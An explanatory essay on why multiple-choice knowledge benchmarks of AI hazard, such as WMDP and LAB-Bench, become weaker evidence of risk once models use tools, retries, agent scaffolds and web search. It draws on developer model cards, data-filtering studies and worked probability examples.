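# How tools, agents and image reading weaken knowledge tests of AI hazard

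## What knowledge tests of hazard measure and how they came to stand for risk

A knowledge test of AI hazard is a fixed set of exam questions, or static benchmark, on subjects that could be useful to a weapon-maker or a hacker. An AI model answers each question from memory, in a single turn, and a program marks the answers against a key. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and governments run them too, because a model that knows a lot about dangerous subjects might help someone do serious harm. Two of the most widely used sets date from 2024, when most people used AI through chatbots, typing a question and getting a typed answer.

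Hazard here means the harm a system could help someone cause. Risk also depends on who tries to cause that harm, what they can obtain and what stops them. A knowledge test measures only what the system knows, which is one part of hazard.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is a typical user of knowledge tests. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private question sets, one for chemistry and one for biology, that cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or equivalent experience averaged 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set. A model first outscored the biologists in 2024, and later models have scored far higher than they did. AISI adds that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher gives, and it tests protocol writing and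 troubleshooting separately. Much of the argument about knowledge tests is over how far knowledge falls short of that support.

### Why evaluators use a proxy

Evaluators want to know how much a model raises the chance that a particular person succeeds in causing a disaster. Nobody can measure that, because experimenters cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon and real attempts are too rare to provide enough data. Evaluators therefore use a proxy, a cheap measurement used in place of a quantity that is too expensive or dangerous to measure directly.

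Exam questions are an attractive proxy for risk, mostly for practical reasons. Once a set exists, a program can mark thousands of answers without an expert, and every developer can run the same set on every new model. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, point out that question benchmarks are the only biological evaluations that anyone can easily compare numerically over time and across companies. They also suspect that developers reuse existing tests because doing so takes less work than inventing new ones. They expect studies of people working in a laboratory, the most realistic alternative, to be too expensive to repeat for every release.

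### The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy

The best-known set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, of which 1,273 are on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

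A good question about how to build a weapon is itself instruction, and a public answer key would make it available to everyone. Li and colleagues therefore sorted knowledge into three levels. The lowest is ordinary textbook material, which they wanted models to keep, and the highest is directly dangerous material, which they left out. WMDP's questions come from the middle level, which covers precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. The team then removed anything sensitive or subject to US export controls. A model can therefore answer all 3,668 questions correctly without producing a single dangerous instruction. The score is correlated with the hazard because models that know the middle level probably know some of the highest one.

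The questions are multiple choice, as in a school exam. A harmless example in the same format is "Which part of a cell supplies most of its chemical energy?", with the nucleus, the ribosome, the mitochondrion and the outer membrane as options. WMDP would not include this question because it belongs to the bottom level. A model that guesses at random scores 25%.

Li and colleagues also wanted WMDP to measure how well unlearning works, which explains a good deal about its design. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it no longer holds some body of knowledge. Developers mostly rely on training models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers find ways around refusals. Even then, they can't extract knowledge that the model never had or has lost. To test an unlearning method, a researcher records a model's scores on WMDP and on a general exam, applies the method, and runs both again. The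 method succeeds if the WMDP score drops towards 25% while the general score barely changes. Researchers still use WMDP this way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses papers and documents supplied with WMDP as the material to forget and a collection of Wikipedia text as the material to keep, and counts a lower WMDP score as better.

A closed-book exam, which the model answers from memory alone, is the right instrument for that job, because the researcher wants to know what remains inside the model and letting it look things up would spoil the measurement. There is no particular reason to expect the same exam to show whether a product built on the model could help somebody do harm. That origin may also explain Ho and Berg's complaint that many WMDP items look like science quiz questions and bear little resemblance to practical work.

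### Protocol and sequence questions in LAB-Bench

LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, is a more practical test. The research organisation FutureHouse released it in 2024 to find out whether AI systems could be useful assistants in biology research. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) lists 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories, but calls the benchmark LAB-Bench2, which is the name of its successor. Some categories require a model to read figures or search databases. ProtocolQA and SeqQA, two categories that work as plain text, appear regularly in safety documents.

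A protocol is the written procedure for an experiment. To make a ProtocolQA question, the writers take a published protocol, change or delete a step, describe what goes wrong as a result, and ask which of several corrections would fix it. In a kitchen version, a yoghurt recipe might leave out the step of letting the hot milk cool before adding the starter culture. The milk would never thicken, and the correct answer would restore the cooling step. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assessed the risks of a coding model before its release, used 82 such questions, so each question was worth more than one percentage point of the score.

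SeqQA deals with strings of DNA letters, and Meta's version has 15 kinds of task. One of the simplest is to calculate GC content, the share of letters in a stretch of DNA that are G or C. If a stretch has 40 letters, of which 9 are G and 13 are C, the answer is 55%. One line of code can do this arithmetic.

FutureHouse did not design LAB-Bench to measure dangerous ability, and Ho and Berg doubt that it measures this well. The errors in ProtocolQA are artificial, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the mistakes people make in the lab. A would-be attacker could also download the correct protocol. Still, *LABBench2* (2026), the paper on the successor benchmark, reports that ProtocolQA was very difficult for models at release, even in multiple-choice form.

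### How the scores entered release decisions

By mid-2025, question sets made up a large part of what developers published about biological hazard. Ho and Berg reviewed documents from eight developers and found no published information on whether four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had run any biological evaluations. Among the others, automatically marked question benchmarks made up about 40% of biological evaluations at Anthropic (four of ten, for Claude Opus 4), 50% at OpenAI (two of four, for o3 and o4-mini) and 80% at Google DeepMind (four of five, for Gemini 2.5 Pro). Because these counts are small, the percentages are only a rough indication of how much developers relied on question sets. Adding or removing one evaluation would have moved OpenAI's share by at least ten points.

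The review's other main finding was saturation, which means that models score so near the maximum that a test no longer distinguishes between them. In early 2023 models mostly scored below human experts on the public biology sets. Two years later they had passed the experts on most of them and were nearing full marks. Ho and Berg judged two of the three sets that developers used most, WMDP and LAB-Bench, to be largely saturated. The exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems.

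Developers continue to publish WMDP scores. The table gives biology and chemistry results from three of their documents: xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), Meta's report comparing its Code World Model with three other open models, and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026).

| Model | Date of document | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
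| Grok 4.5 | August 2026 | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 90.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | May 2026 | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | May 2026 | 86.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | May 2026 | 83.2% | 65.9% |
| Code World Model | May 2026 | 78.1% | 64.6% |
| Nova Premier | January 2026 | 84% | 66% |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | January 2026 | about 82% | 71% |
| Nova 1.0 Pro | January 2026 | 82% | 63% |

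Scores in the biology column are saturated. Grok 4.6 is newer and more capable than Grok 4.5 but scores 0.9 points lower. Meta puts the margin of error on the same 1,273 questions at around two points, so a gap of that size doesn't show which model knows more biology. Chemistry scores range from 63% to 87%, which leaves more room for improvement.

Evaluators use "saturated" in different ways, however. Some apply it when models outscore human experts, others only when models approach full marks. Ho and Berg correct Anthropic on this point, because its model card for Claude 4 called the virology test saturated when the best score by any model was 43.8%. LAB-Bench is also less saturated than the 2025 review suggests. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reports SeqQA scores from 54% to 94% across seven systems, so the test can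 still distinguish between them.

Exam marks came to stand for risk partly through the thresholds that developers set for themselves. Amazon's framework sets its threshold at a model that could guide a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. One of the measures Amazon uses to assess models against that threshold is WMDP, which tests how much hazardous knowledge a model recalls. Recalling such knowledge is far less than guiding a non-expert through producing and deploying a weapon, and Amazon also commissioned studies of people working with the model. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) names WMDP among the benchmarks the company revises as industry standards develop, and the Grok 4.6 card treats its biology and chemistry question sets as safety-threshold evaluations.

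Meta's Code World Model scored at or below comparable open models on nearly every test, including WMDP, and Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the existing risk. Because this argument compares models, it doesn't depend on what a score of 78% means in a laboratory, only on other models scoring as high or higher. But it holds only if the test ranks models in order of the hazard they pose.

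### Rule-out and rule-in

Evaluators treat a low score as evidence that a model lacks a capability (a rule-out) and a high score as evidence that it has the capability (a rule-in). Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. Ho and Berg likewise consider a poor result a good sign but call a good result "highly ambiguous". Knowledge alone does not provide equipment, materials or practical skill, so some researchers have turned to laboratory studies with novices.

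Inferring low risk from a low score looked safer than inferring high risk from a high one, because knowledge seemed necessary for giving help, even if it was not sufficient. The argument was that helping someone build a weapon takes certain knowledge, and the test samples that knowledge or knowledge that usually goes with it, so a model that fails the test lacks something it would need. This was a reasonable argument for a chatbot in 2024. Li and colleagues also offered some evidence for it, reporting that models with lower WMDP scores were less capable of malicious use.

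But the argument needs two further assumptions. The first is that the score reflects the best the model can do. Evaluators call the work of getting that best performance elicitation, and even a multiple-choice exam requires some. Meta found that its model did better on the text-only biology and chemistry tests with no standing instructions. Two of the four models it tested sometimes gave answers in the wrong format, so Meta used another model to extract the intended choice before marking. Without that step, some correct choices would have been marked wrong.

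The other assumption, that the model has nowhere else to get the knowledge, was true of a chatbot with no tools but is false of a system that can search the web.

Saturation also makes it harder to rule out hazard. Once nearly every new model scores 80% or 90%, evaluators have no low scores to rely on, only high ones, which are ambiguous. Anthropic faced a similar problem in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" protections. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer clearly rule that out. Ho and Berg thought the decision largely justified, although they did not think the existing evaluations gave strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. xAI, by contrast, concluded that Grok 4.6 falls below its thresholds for dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses) and would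 give limited practical help to someone already trained. The model card's biology chapter does include harder tests than WMDP, but a 90% score is odd support for ruling out hazard, and the chapter does not give the thresholds as numbers.

### What a test for chatbots leaves out

In a knowledge test, a model answers each question once, without looking anything up or running a calculation. It cannot try something, see it fail and try again, and no question takes hours of work. WMDP and the text parts of LAB-Bench also contain no photographs of failed experiments. These limits did not matter much while AI products had the same ones.

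Many current products are agents. An agent is a model that takes actions with tools in a loop. It acts, sees the result, and continues until it stops or runs out of budget. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and loop. The budget is usually a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write during one attempt and roughly measures computing effort. Tokens are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, though a model may reason at length before giving it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes a coding model that works coherently over millions of tokens on one task.

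The agent in Meta's report is about the simplest one could build. For the hacking exercises, Meta gave each model two tools, a command line and the programming language Python. The model writes code, the scaffold runs it and sends back the output, and the model writes its next step based on that output. Each model got ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at every exercise, and Meta counted an exercise as solved if any attempt succeeded, because a real attacker can also try more than once. Meta warns that testing with such basic tools may still underestimate what the same models could do in a richer scaffold.

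## Why the same score can mean more hazard in a different system

Meta's Code World Model scored 78.1% on WMDP biology. Putting the same model in a richer scaffold, with a browser, more tools and a larger budget, would not change that score, because the exam allows none of those things. But it may greatly change what the model could help somebody do.

A model's score on a knowledge test, S, is its rate of success under fixed conditions. The hazard, H, is the chance that it succeeds at some harmful task under a real user's conditions, including whatever tools, time and second attempts the user has. Evaluators use S as a proxy for H by assuming a relation, H = f(S), which is usually an unwritten judgement such as "a chatbot that gets 60% on this exam couldn't help an amateur much". But H also depends on the user's conditions, c, so the relation should be H = f(S, c). People who formed their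 judgement on chatbots learned the relation for one value of c, and when c changes, H can change even if S stays the same.

### Five steps at 60%

As an invented example, suppose a model scores 60% on a knowledge test and has a 60% chance of getting each step right in a five-step task that draws on the same material. If every step is necessary and the steps succeed or fail independently, its chance of completing the task is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

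If the model now has tools that reveal when a step has failed, and can retry that step once, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Each step therefore succeeds with probability 0.84, and the whole task with probability 0.84⁵, or about 42%. The model's knowledge is unchanged and it would still score 60% on the test, but it finishes the task more than five times as often. Each step is only 1.4 times as likely to succeed as before, but over five steps that gain compounds to 1.4⁵, or about 5.4.

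Because the chances of success at each step multiply, one step that software can't improve can also keep the overall chance low. Suppose one of the five steps is manual, and its chance of success stays at 0.1 whatever software the user has. The whole task then succeeds with probability 0.84⁴ × 0.1, or about 5%, which is lower than the 8% for the original chatbot on a task with no manual step. The tools still raise the chance of success nearly fourfold, from 1.3% without retries to 5% on the same task. How much tools add to biological hazard therefore depends heavily on how many such manual steps a task has and how badly people do at them.

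### When the steps are not independent

That calculation assumes the steps are independent, but a model that can do one step can probably do the others. In the extreme case, where it manages either all five steps or none, the chatbot's chance of finishing is 60% instead of 8%. If success at one step makes success at the others more likely, the true figure lies between the two, and an evaluator who tests the steps separately and multiplies the results will underestimate the original chatbot's chance of finishing.

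Retries help less when attempts resemble each other. A second attempt helps if the first failed through bad luck, but not if the model lacks some piece of knowledge and will fail the same way again. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by the research organisation METR on how long a task AI agents can complete, suggests that both kinds of failure are common. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate on a single attempt is 50%. One retry would raise that to 75% if every attempt were independent. With METR's pattern, one retry raises it only to about 58%, and no number of retries raises it above two thirds.

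The example also assumes that the model detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, each step succeeds 72% of the time and the whole task succeeds about 19% of the time, instead of 42%.

Knowledge tests seem to be a poor measure of how well a model notices and repairs mistakes. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models' results on ordinary benchmarks with their behaviour as customer-service agents for a simulated bank. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 all scored between 91.0% and 91.6% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge, but their scores for recovering from errors were 40.7, 68.3 and 69.4 out of 100. Of the seven agent skills in the study, recovering from errors and knowing when to stop were the hardest to predict from benchmark scores. The invented model's exam mark is therefore a poor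 measure of the ability that took the model from 8% to 42%.

### What a low score still rules out

Bayes' rule shows how much weaker a rule-out becomes. It combines the prior probability, which is how likely something seemed before the test, with how often each test result occurs when that thing is true and when it is false.

The numbers in this example are again invented. An evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. On the evaluator's knowledge test, 90% of incapable models score low, and so do 5% of capable ones. Among 1,000 such models, 200 would be capable and 800 would not. The low scorers would be 720 incapable models and 10 capable ones, so the chance that a low scorer is capable is 10 in 730, or about 1.4%.

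Then tools become common, and some models that can't recall the material manage the task anyway, by looking things up or by trial and error. Suppose the share of capable models that score low rises from 5% to 40%. There are now 80 capable models among 800 low scorers:

P(capable | low score) = (0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.10

The evaluator sees the same low score as before, but the chance that the model is dangerous has gone from about 1.4% to 10%.

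Even this calculation overstates how reassuring a low score is, because it keeps the prior at 20%. Tools that let low-scoring models succeed should also make the capability more common. If the prior doubles to 40%, the chance of capability after a low score is about 23%, which is higher than the evaluator's 20% estimate before any testing under the old conditions.

### Ceilings, shifts and changed rankings

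A test can lose its connection with hazard in three ways, and each one undermines a different kind of safety argument.

The most familiar reason is saturation, also called a ceiling. If 95% of capable models and 90% of incapable ones score high, a high score raises a 20% prior probability that a model is capable to only 21%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing. Agent tests saturate too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines why some people thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview, and many of the tests were nearly saturated. Newer, harder tests have since revealed a large gap between the two models in the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks.

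The highest possible score can also be well below 100%, because some items are faulty or impossible. ExploitGym, one of the newer tests, estimates that only 60% to 70% of the software flaws it includes allow the kind of attack it requires. A model that scores 65% on it may therefore already have reached the maximum.

The invented five-step task shows a shift, where the same score comes to mean a higher level of ability. A shift is harder to spot than a ceiling because scores may still be well spread out and better models may still score higher. But it invalidates any fixed pass mark. If a developer decided in 2024 that models scoring below 60% were safe, the reason for choosing 60% no longer holds.

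Rankings can also change, so that the model with the lower exam score becomes the more capable agent. Meta's comparative case for releasing its Code World Model could still hold if a shift affected all the models equally, but not if their ranking changed. *Same Biology, Different Scores* provides some early evidence of such changes in biology, reporting that the order of models can flip depending on whether a task requires code.

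### How well question scores predict agent scores

All this may matter less than it seems to, because scores on very different tests tend to rise together. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Even for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median is 0.68. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this pattern to place many benchmarks and models on a single scale of capability. If one general ability lies behind most scores, a knowledge test partly measures that ability, and a model that does well on it will probably also make a good agent, even though no question involves taking an action.

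Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tested this idea early in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. A single component, roughly a weighted average of benchmark scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in models' scores on standard benchmarks. Using only the weaker models, they then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict scores on two agent benchmarks from a few such components, and extended it to the strongest tenth of models. The curve closely predicted GPT-4's agent scores. This was impressive at the time, although the strongest tenth was only a handful of models and the agent tasks of 2023 were short by current standards.

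Later tests of the idea have given mixed results. In the most favourable, *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) searched 19 ordinary benchmarks for the 100 items that best predicted scores on each of four agent benchmarks, three of which involve fixing or testing software. For models left out of the fitting, the predictions missed the real score by 3.8 points on average and picked the better of two models 84% of the time. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistician's blog post, reports an even tighter fit between a general capability index and METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. The index explained more than 99% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. But METR could not check the post's prediction of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview, because the longest task in its set takes 30 hours and it regards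 its own measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

Guo and colleagues got a much weaker result from their simulated bank, where scores on ordinary benchmarks predicted the agents' success with a rank correlation of only 0.42. The predictions were off by an average of 6.9 points, compared with 8.5 for guessing the average of the other models. Method probably explains much of the difference from Song and colleagues' result. Song and colleagues chose test items that predicted the target and left out one model at a time, so a closely related model often remained in the data. Guo and colleagues used a fixed set of benchmarks and left out each developer's whole family of models. An evaluator giving a standard hazard exam to a model from an unfamiliar developer is closer to Guo and colleagues' situation, although their study tested only one kind of task.

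Correlations between benchmarks also depend on the range of models compared. A 2025 model will beat a 2019 model at almost anything, so including both pushes every correlation up, as Epoch AI warns about its own figures. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks. A plain average of eleven of them explained about 77% of the variation in a held-out benchmark of professional or agent work. But the eleven included other benchmarks of that kind, so this isn't a pure test of whether question-answering scores predict how well models act. The main common factor also closely tracked release date.

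Among models of similar strength, the relation between question-test scores and agent performance often looks weak. *APTBench* (2025) shows most models scoring between 80 and 90 on MMLU, an older general-knowledge exam, while their scores on Terminal-Bench, which sets agents tasks on a command line, range from 15 to over 40. The model with the best MMLU score did worse on Terminal-Bench than many models with lower MMLU scores. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found only weak correlations across ten models between question tests on long documents and performance as agents. A developer is also comparing models of similar strength when deciding whether a new model is more hazardous than its nearest competitors.

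Nobody knows why scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests that one deep ability may improve everything, or that developers may be training many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. The essay finds a little evidence for the second explanation in a smaller pattern, in which Anthropic's Claude models are good at agent tasks and weaker at vision and mathematics. If the second explanation is right, the correlation will last only as long as developers keep improving everything together. When developers use unlearning, they are deliberately trying to break this correlation.

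### Why a good correlation can hide a bad pass mark

Even if the optimists are right that the ranking of models never changes, a fixed pass mark can still be badly wrong. Correlation only shows that the test puts models in the right order, and a pass mark also depends on calibration, which is about what a particular score means. For example, a thermometer that always reads ten degrees too low is perfectly correlated with the temperature, even though every reading is wrong.

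The table applies the earlier formulas to the invented five-step task for models with different scores, and shows how far apart the two can be. It again assumes that the steps are independent and that the chance of success at each step equals the score.

| Knowledge score | Finishes the task, no retries | Finishes the task, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 24% |
| 60% | 8% | 42% |
| 70% | 17% | 62% |
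| 80% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 59% | 95% |

The models are in the same order in all three columns, so every rank correlation is 1. Suppose a developer won't release a model that finishes the task more than 10% of the time. The highest acceptable knowledge score is then 63% without retries and 39% with them. A model that scores 50% would meet the 63% limit, but with retries it would finish the task 24% of the time.

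Scaffolds also change the scores predicted for real benchmarks. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted how well the best agents would do in January 2026 from ratings based on which chatbot's answers people prefer. They needed separate curves for a simple scaffold and for the best public scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the same predicted chat rating gave 54% with the simple scaffold and 87% with the best ones. On Cybench, a set of 40 contained hacking exercises, it gave 55% and 66%. They warned that both forecasts might be too low, because their method left out the gains from letting models do more computing on each task.

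The same score can mean more hazard in a different system partly because exam marks have no fixed unit. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, scoring six out of ten where someone else scores four doesn't make you 50% better at mathematics. The gap between two scores gets its meaning from comparison with something else, and that comparison goes out of date. Song and colleagues say their predictions mainly capture the order of models "rather than precise numerical calibration", and they advise refitting with newer models from time to time. All their agent scores came from a single scaffold, so a different one might need a new fit too. Refitting for software bugs means running the agents again, but nobody can safely collect the results needed to do the same for weapons.

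## Browsing and retrieval: using knowledge the model does not hold

Ruling out a hazard because a model fails a closed-book test assumes that the model can't look up what it doesn't know. Search, one of the most common tools that developers add to chatbots, undermines that assumption. An open-book test lets the model consult documents or search. Its score combines memory with skill at finding and reading sources, and a model can be good at one of these and bad at another.

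### How search changes a test of memory

Suppose someone asks an agent which cheese won a small Normandy dairy a medal last spring. The model first has to recognise that it doesn't know, instead of making a plausible guess. It then writes a query, and a search engine returns a ranked list of addresses with a few lines from each page. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, call this step the search and the next one the visit. During the visit, the agent opens the pages it has chosen and extracts what it needs. The extracted text goes into the model's context, the text it can draw on while writing. The model then has to work out whether the dairy's website and a local newspaper describe the same medal, and either answer or search again.

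A simple formula shows what this does to a score. Let k be the share of questions that the model can answer from memory. For the rest, let g be the chance that it notices the gap, s the chance that it finds a good source, and u the chance that it uses the source correctly:

score with search = k + (1 − k) × g × s × u

With invented values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 for the three chances, search lets a model answer about 65% of the questions it can't answer from memory. A model that remembers 30% of the answers then scores 75%, and one that remembers 80% scores 93%. Search narrows the gap between them from 50 points to 18.

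Search can narrow the gap between real models in a similar way. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports results on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. Without tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% and MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5%. With search, they solved 69.8% and 73.0%, so the gap shrank from 24 points to about 3.

The formula is too simple because it assumes that searching never spoils an answer the model already had, and that knowing more doesn't make a model better at searching. *LiveBrowseComp* gives reasons to doubt both. In one experiment, the researchers kept the search tool working but removed every document that supported the right answer. Six models then averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they had no search at all, so fruitless searching had led them away from answers they could have given from memory.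 The models also searched largely to check their own guesses. More than half of their queries started from something the model had come up with itself, and when a search did return supporting evidence, the models used it less than a third of the time.

Search seems to help a model less when it has no good guess to check. The same researchers wrote 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% on them from memory. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed about the same effort for both sets. A low closed-book score is therefore still some evidence that a model will search badly in that subject.

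### Models that never learned the material

The most direct evidence on hazard tests comes from models that developers deliberately trained without hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make open-weight models safer by removing text related to biological threats from the data before training began. They chose this over unlearning because anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, and can often reverse unlearning by doing so.

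They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A baseline model got all of the text. For the others, the team flagged documents containing at least two of about 6,000 technical terms taken from the biology papers supplied with WMDP. A "strong filter" removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A "weak filter" did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage the team used a small classifier to restore some flagged documents, so only about 5% were removed. The models were otherwise trained in the same way, so the missing text should explain any large difference between them.

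Before using WMDP to compare the models, O'Brien and colleagues checked how easily a model could score well without knowing the answers. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46% on the biology questions. Three other models, shown the options without the question, all picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions. The team therefore also reported scores on the remaining 868 questions, which they called robust. They also made a second, harder version, called cloze, in which the evaluator never shows the model the options together and instead calculates the probability the model assigns to each one as an answer. Random guessing scores about 25% on either version.

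| Closed-book test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The 868 robust questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Cloze version (1,076 questions) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the cloze version, the filtered models scored about the same as chance, and their general ability barely declined. On the full WMDP set they scored around 40%, which is lower than the score for always picking the longest option, so it need not reflect partial knowledge.

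For the open-book test, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP biology papers. They asked for questions that experts could answer unaided and that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model answered the questions with and without the abstract.

The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstracts. When given them, it did nearly as well as the unfiltered baseline, according to a blog post about EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* project. A small gap remained, perhaps because the best answers draw on both memory and the text provided. Filtering had removed the knowledge, but the model could still largely use it when the text supplied it.

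Models with similar closed-book scores can also behave very differently once they have the text. The team gave some filtered models circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing when a chosen subject comes up. These models resisted answering correctly even when given the abstract. Yet EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* model page lists cloze scores of 24.4% for the strongly filtered model and 26.1% for the same model with circuit breaking. Both are close to chance, and the model with circuit breaking scores slightly higher. The robust questions do separate the two, at 35.4% and 25.0%. Circuit breaking is also a fragile defence in an open-weight model, because people who have the weights can easily undo it.

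EleutherAI compares the open-book condition to search with perfect retrieval and no misleading or conflicting pages, so the experiment does not show how well a model that lacks the knowledge would do on the real web. In the formula above, g and s are both 1, and the test measures only u. The models were also too basic to operate a browser, and weak for their size. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger, scores 72.4% on the same WMDP questions. Answering a question from one abstract is also much easier than combining many papers into a workable plan.

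### What a low closed-book score can still show

O'Brien and colleagues raise the objection that a model that can help only when a search tool supplies the information probably adds little, because the person could have used the search tool directly. This is convincing when the answer is in a single readable abstract, but less so when a person needs training to know what to look for or to understand what they find. In a study described in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Both groups could reach public text, so the models must have added something else. But those models already had plenty of knowledge, so the study can't show how much help would have come from a model that lacked this knowledge but could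 browse the web.

A low closed-book score is still good evidence about what a model's weights contain if the questions are hard to game. It is therefore useful for testing both filters and unlearning, and for judging a model that people will run without documents. It could also support a safety argument for a hosted model if the developer controls what the model can read. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dual-use knowledge out of the model and let only trusted users connect the model to a database containing that knowledge.

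If an agent has open access to the web, the same score is weak evidence about any hazard that rests on published information, so an evaluator would also need an open-book score. A model that does badly even when given the right passage provides much better evidence of inability than one that fails to recall the information, again assuming that the evaluator got the model's best performance.

### Finding biological data

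When a test supplies the right passage, the model doesn't have to find it. AISI tests whether models can find information by asking them to design plasmids, which are circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. Designing one on a computer means identifying the right DNA fragments, retrieving their sequences from databases, joining them in the right order and saving the result as a text file. AISI gave models web search and bioinformatics software, and tested retrieval at two levels of difficulty.

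In the easy variant, the model receives the database keys of the sequences, so it only has to query the database. In the hard variant, AISI asks for the fragments that make up a virus without naming them, so the model has to work out which sequences it needs and how to find them. Models improved on both variants, and by the time of the report they could retrieve sequences from high-level instructions alone. A closed-book exam would not measure this ability, since nobody expects a model or a biologist to recite long DNA sequences from memory.

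The models still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish, for example by joining sequences in the wrong order. AISI nevertheless thinks AI help might cut the work from weeks to days, mostly because agents can gather information from several sources and use specialist tools. Both can be true if a person with some expertise corrects the model's mistakes, but a novice might not notice that the sequences were in the wrong order. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so newer ones may well do better at the full task.

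Retrieval can also be unreliable, even for strong agents. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026), an essay published by Anthropic, describes a test of whether agents could assemble complete sets of virus records from NCBI Virus. Researchers use this public database to track outbreaks and design diagnostic tests. The test has 120 realistic requests covering 40 pathogens, and people checked the correct number of records for each. Six systems, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, tried every request three times.

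When the systems had to work out their own approach, their average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%. The same system often gave very different answers to the same request. For one request with 266 correct records, Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106, then 15, then 5. Agents missed records when they stopped partway through a long list of results, and included wrong ones when they misapplied filters. They did worse on requests that combined more than three or four conditions. Luebbert blames the database more than the models, because much of the database's filtering works only through a website designed for people to click through.

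Luebbert's team then gave the agents gget virus, a program that carries out such requests in a fixed, repeatable way. Every system's accuracy rose above 90%, with GPT-5.5 the highest at 99.7%, and most of the variation between runs disappeared. In one run where the team had not provided gget virus, GPT-5.5 found and used it on its own, and this was the only one of its three attempts at that request to succeed.

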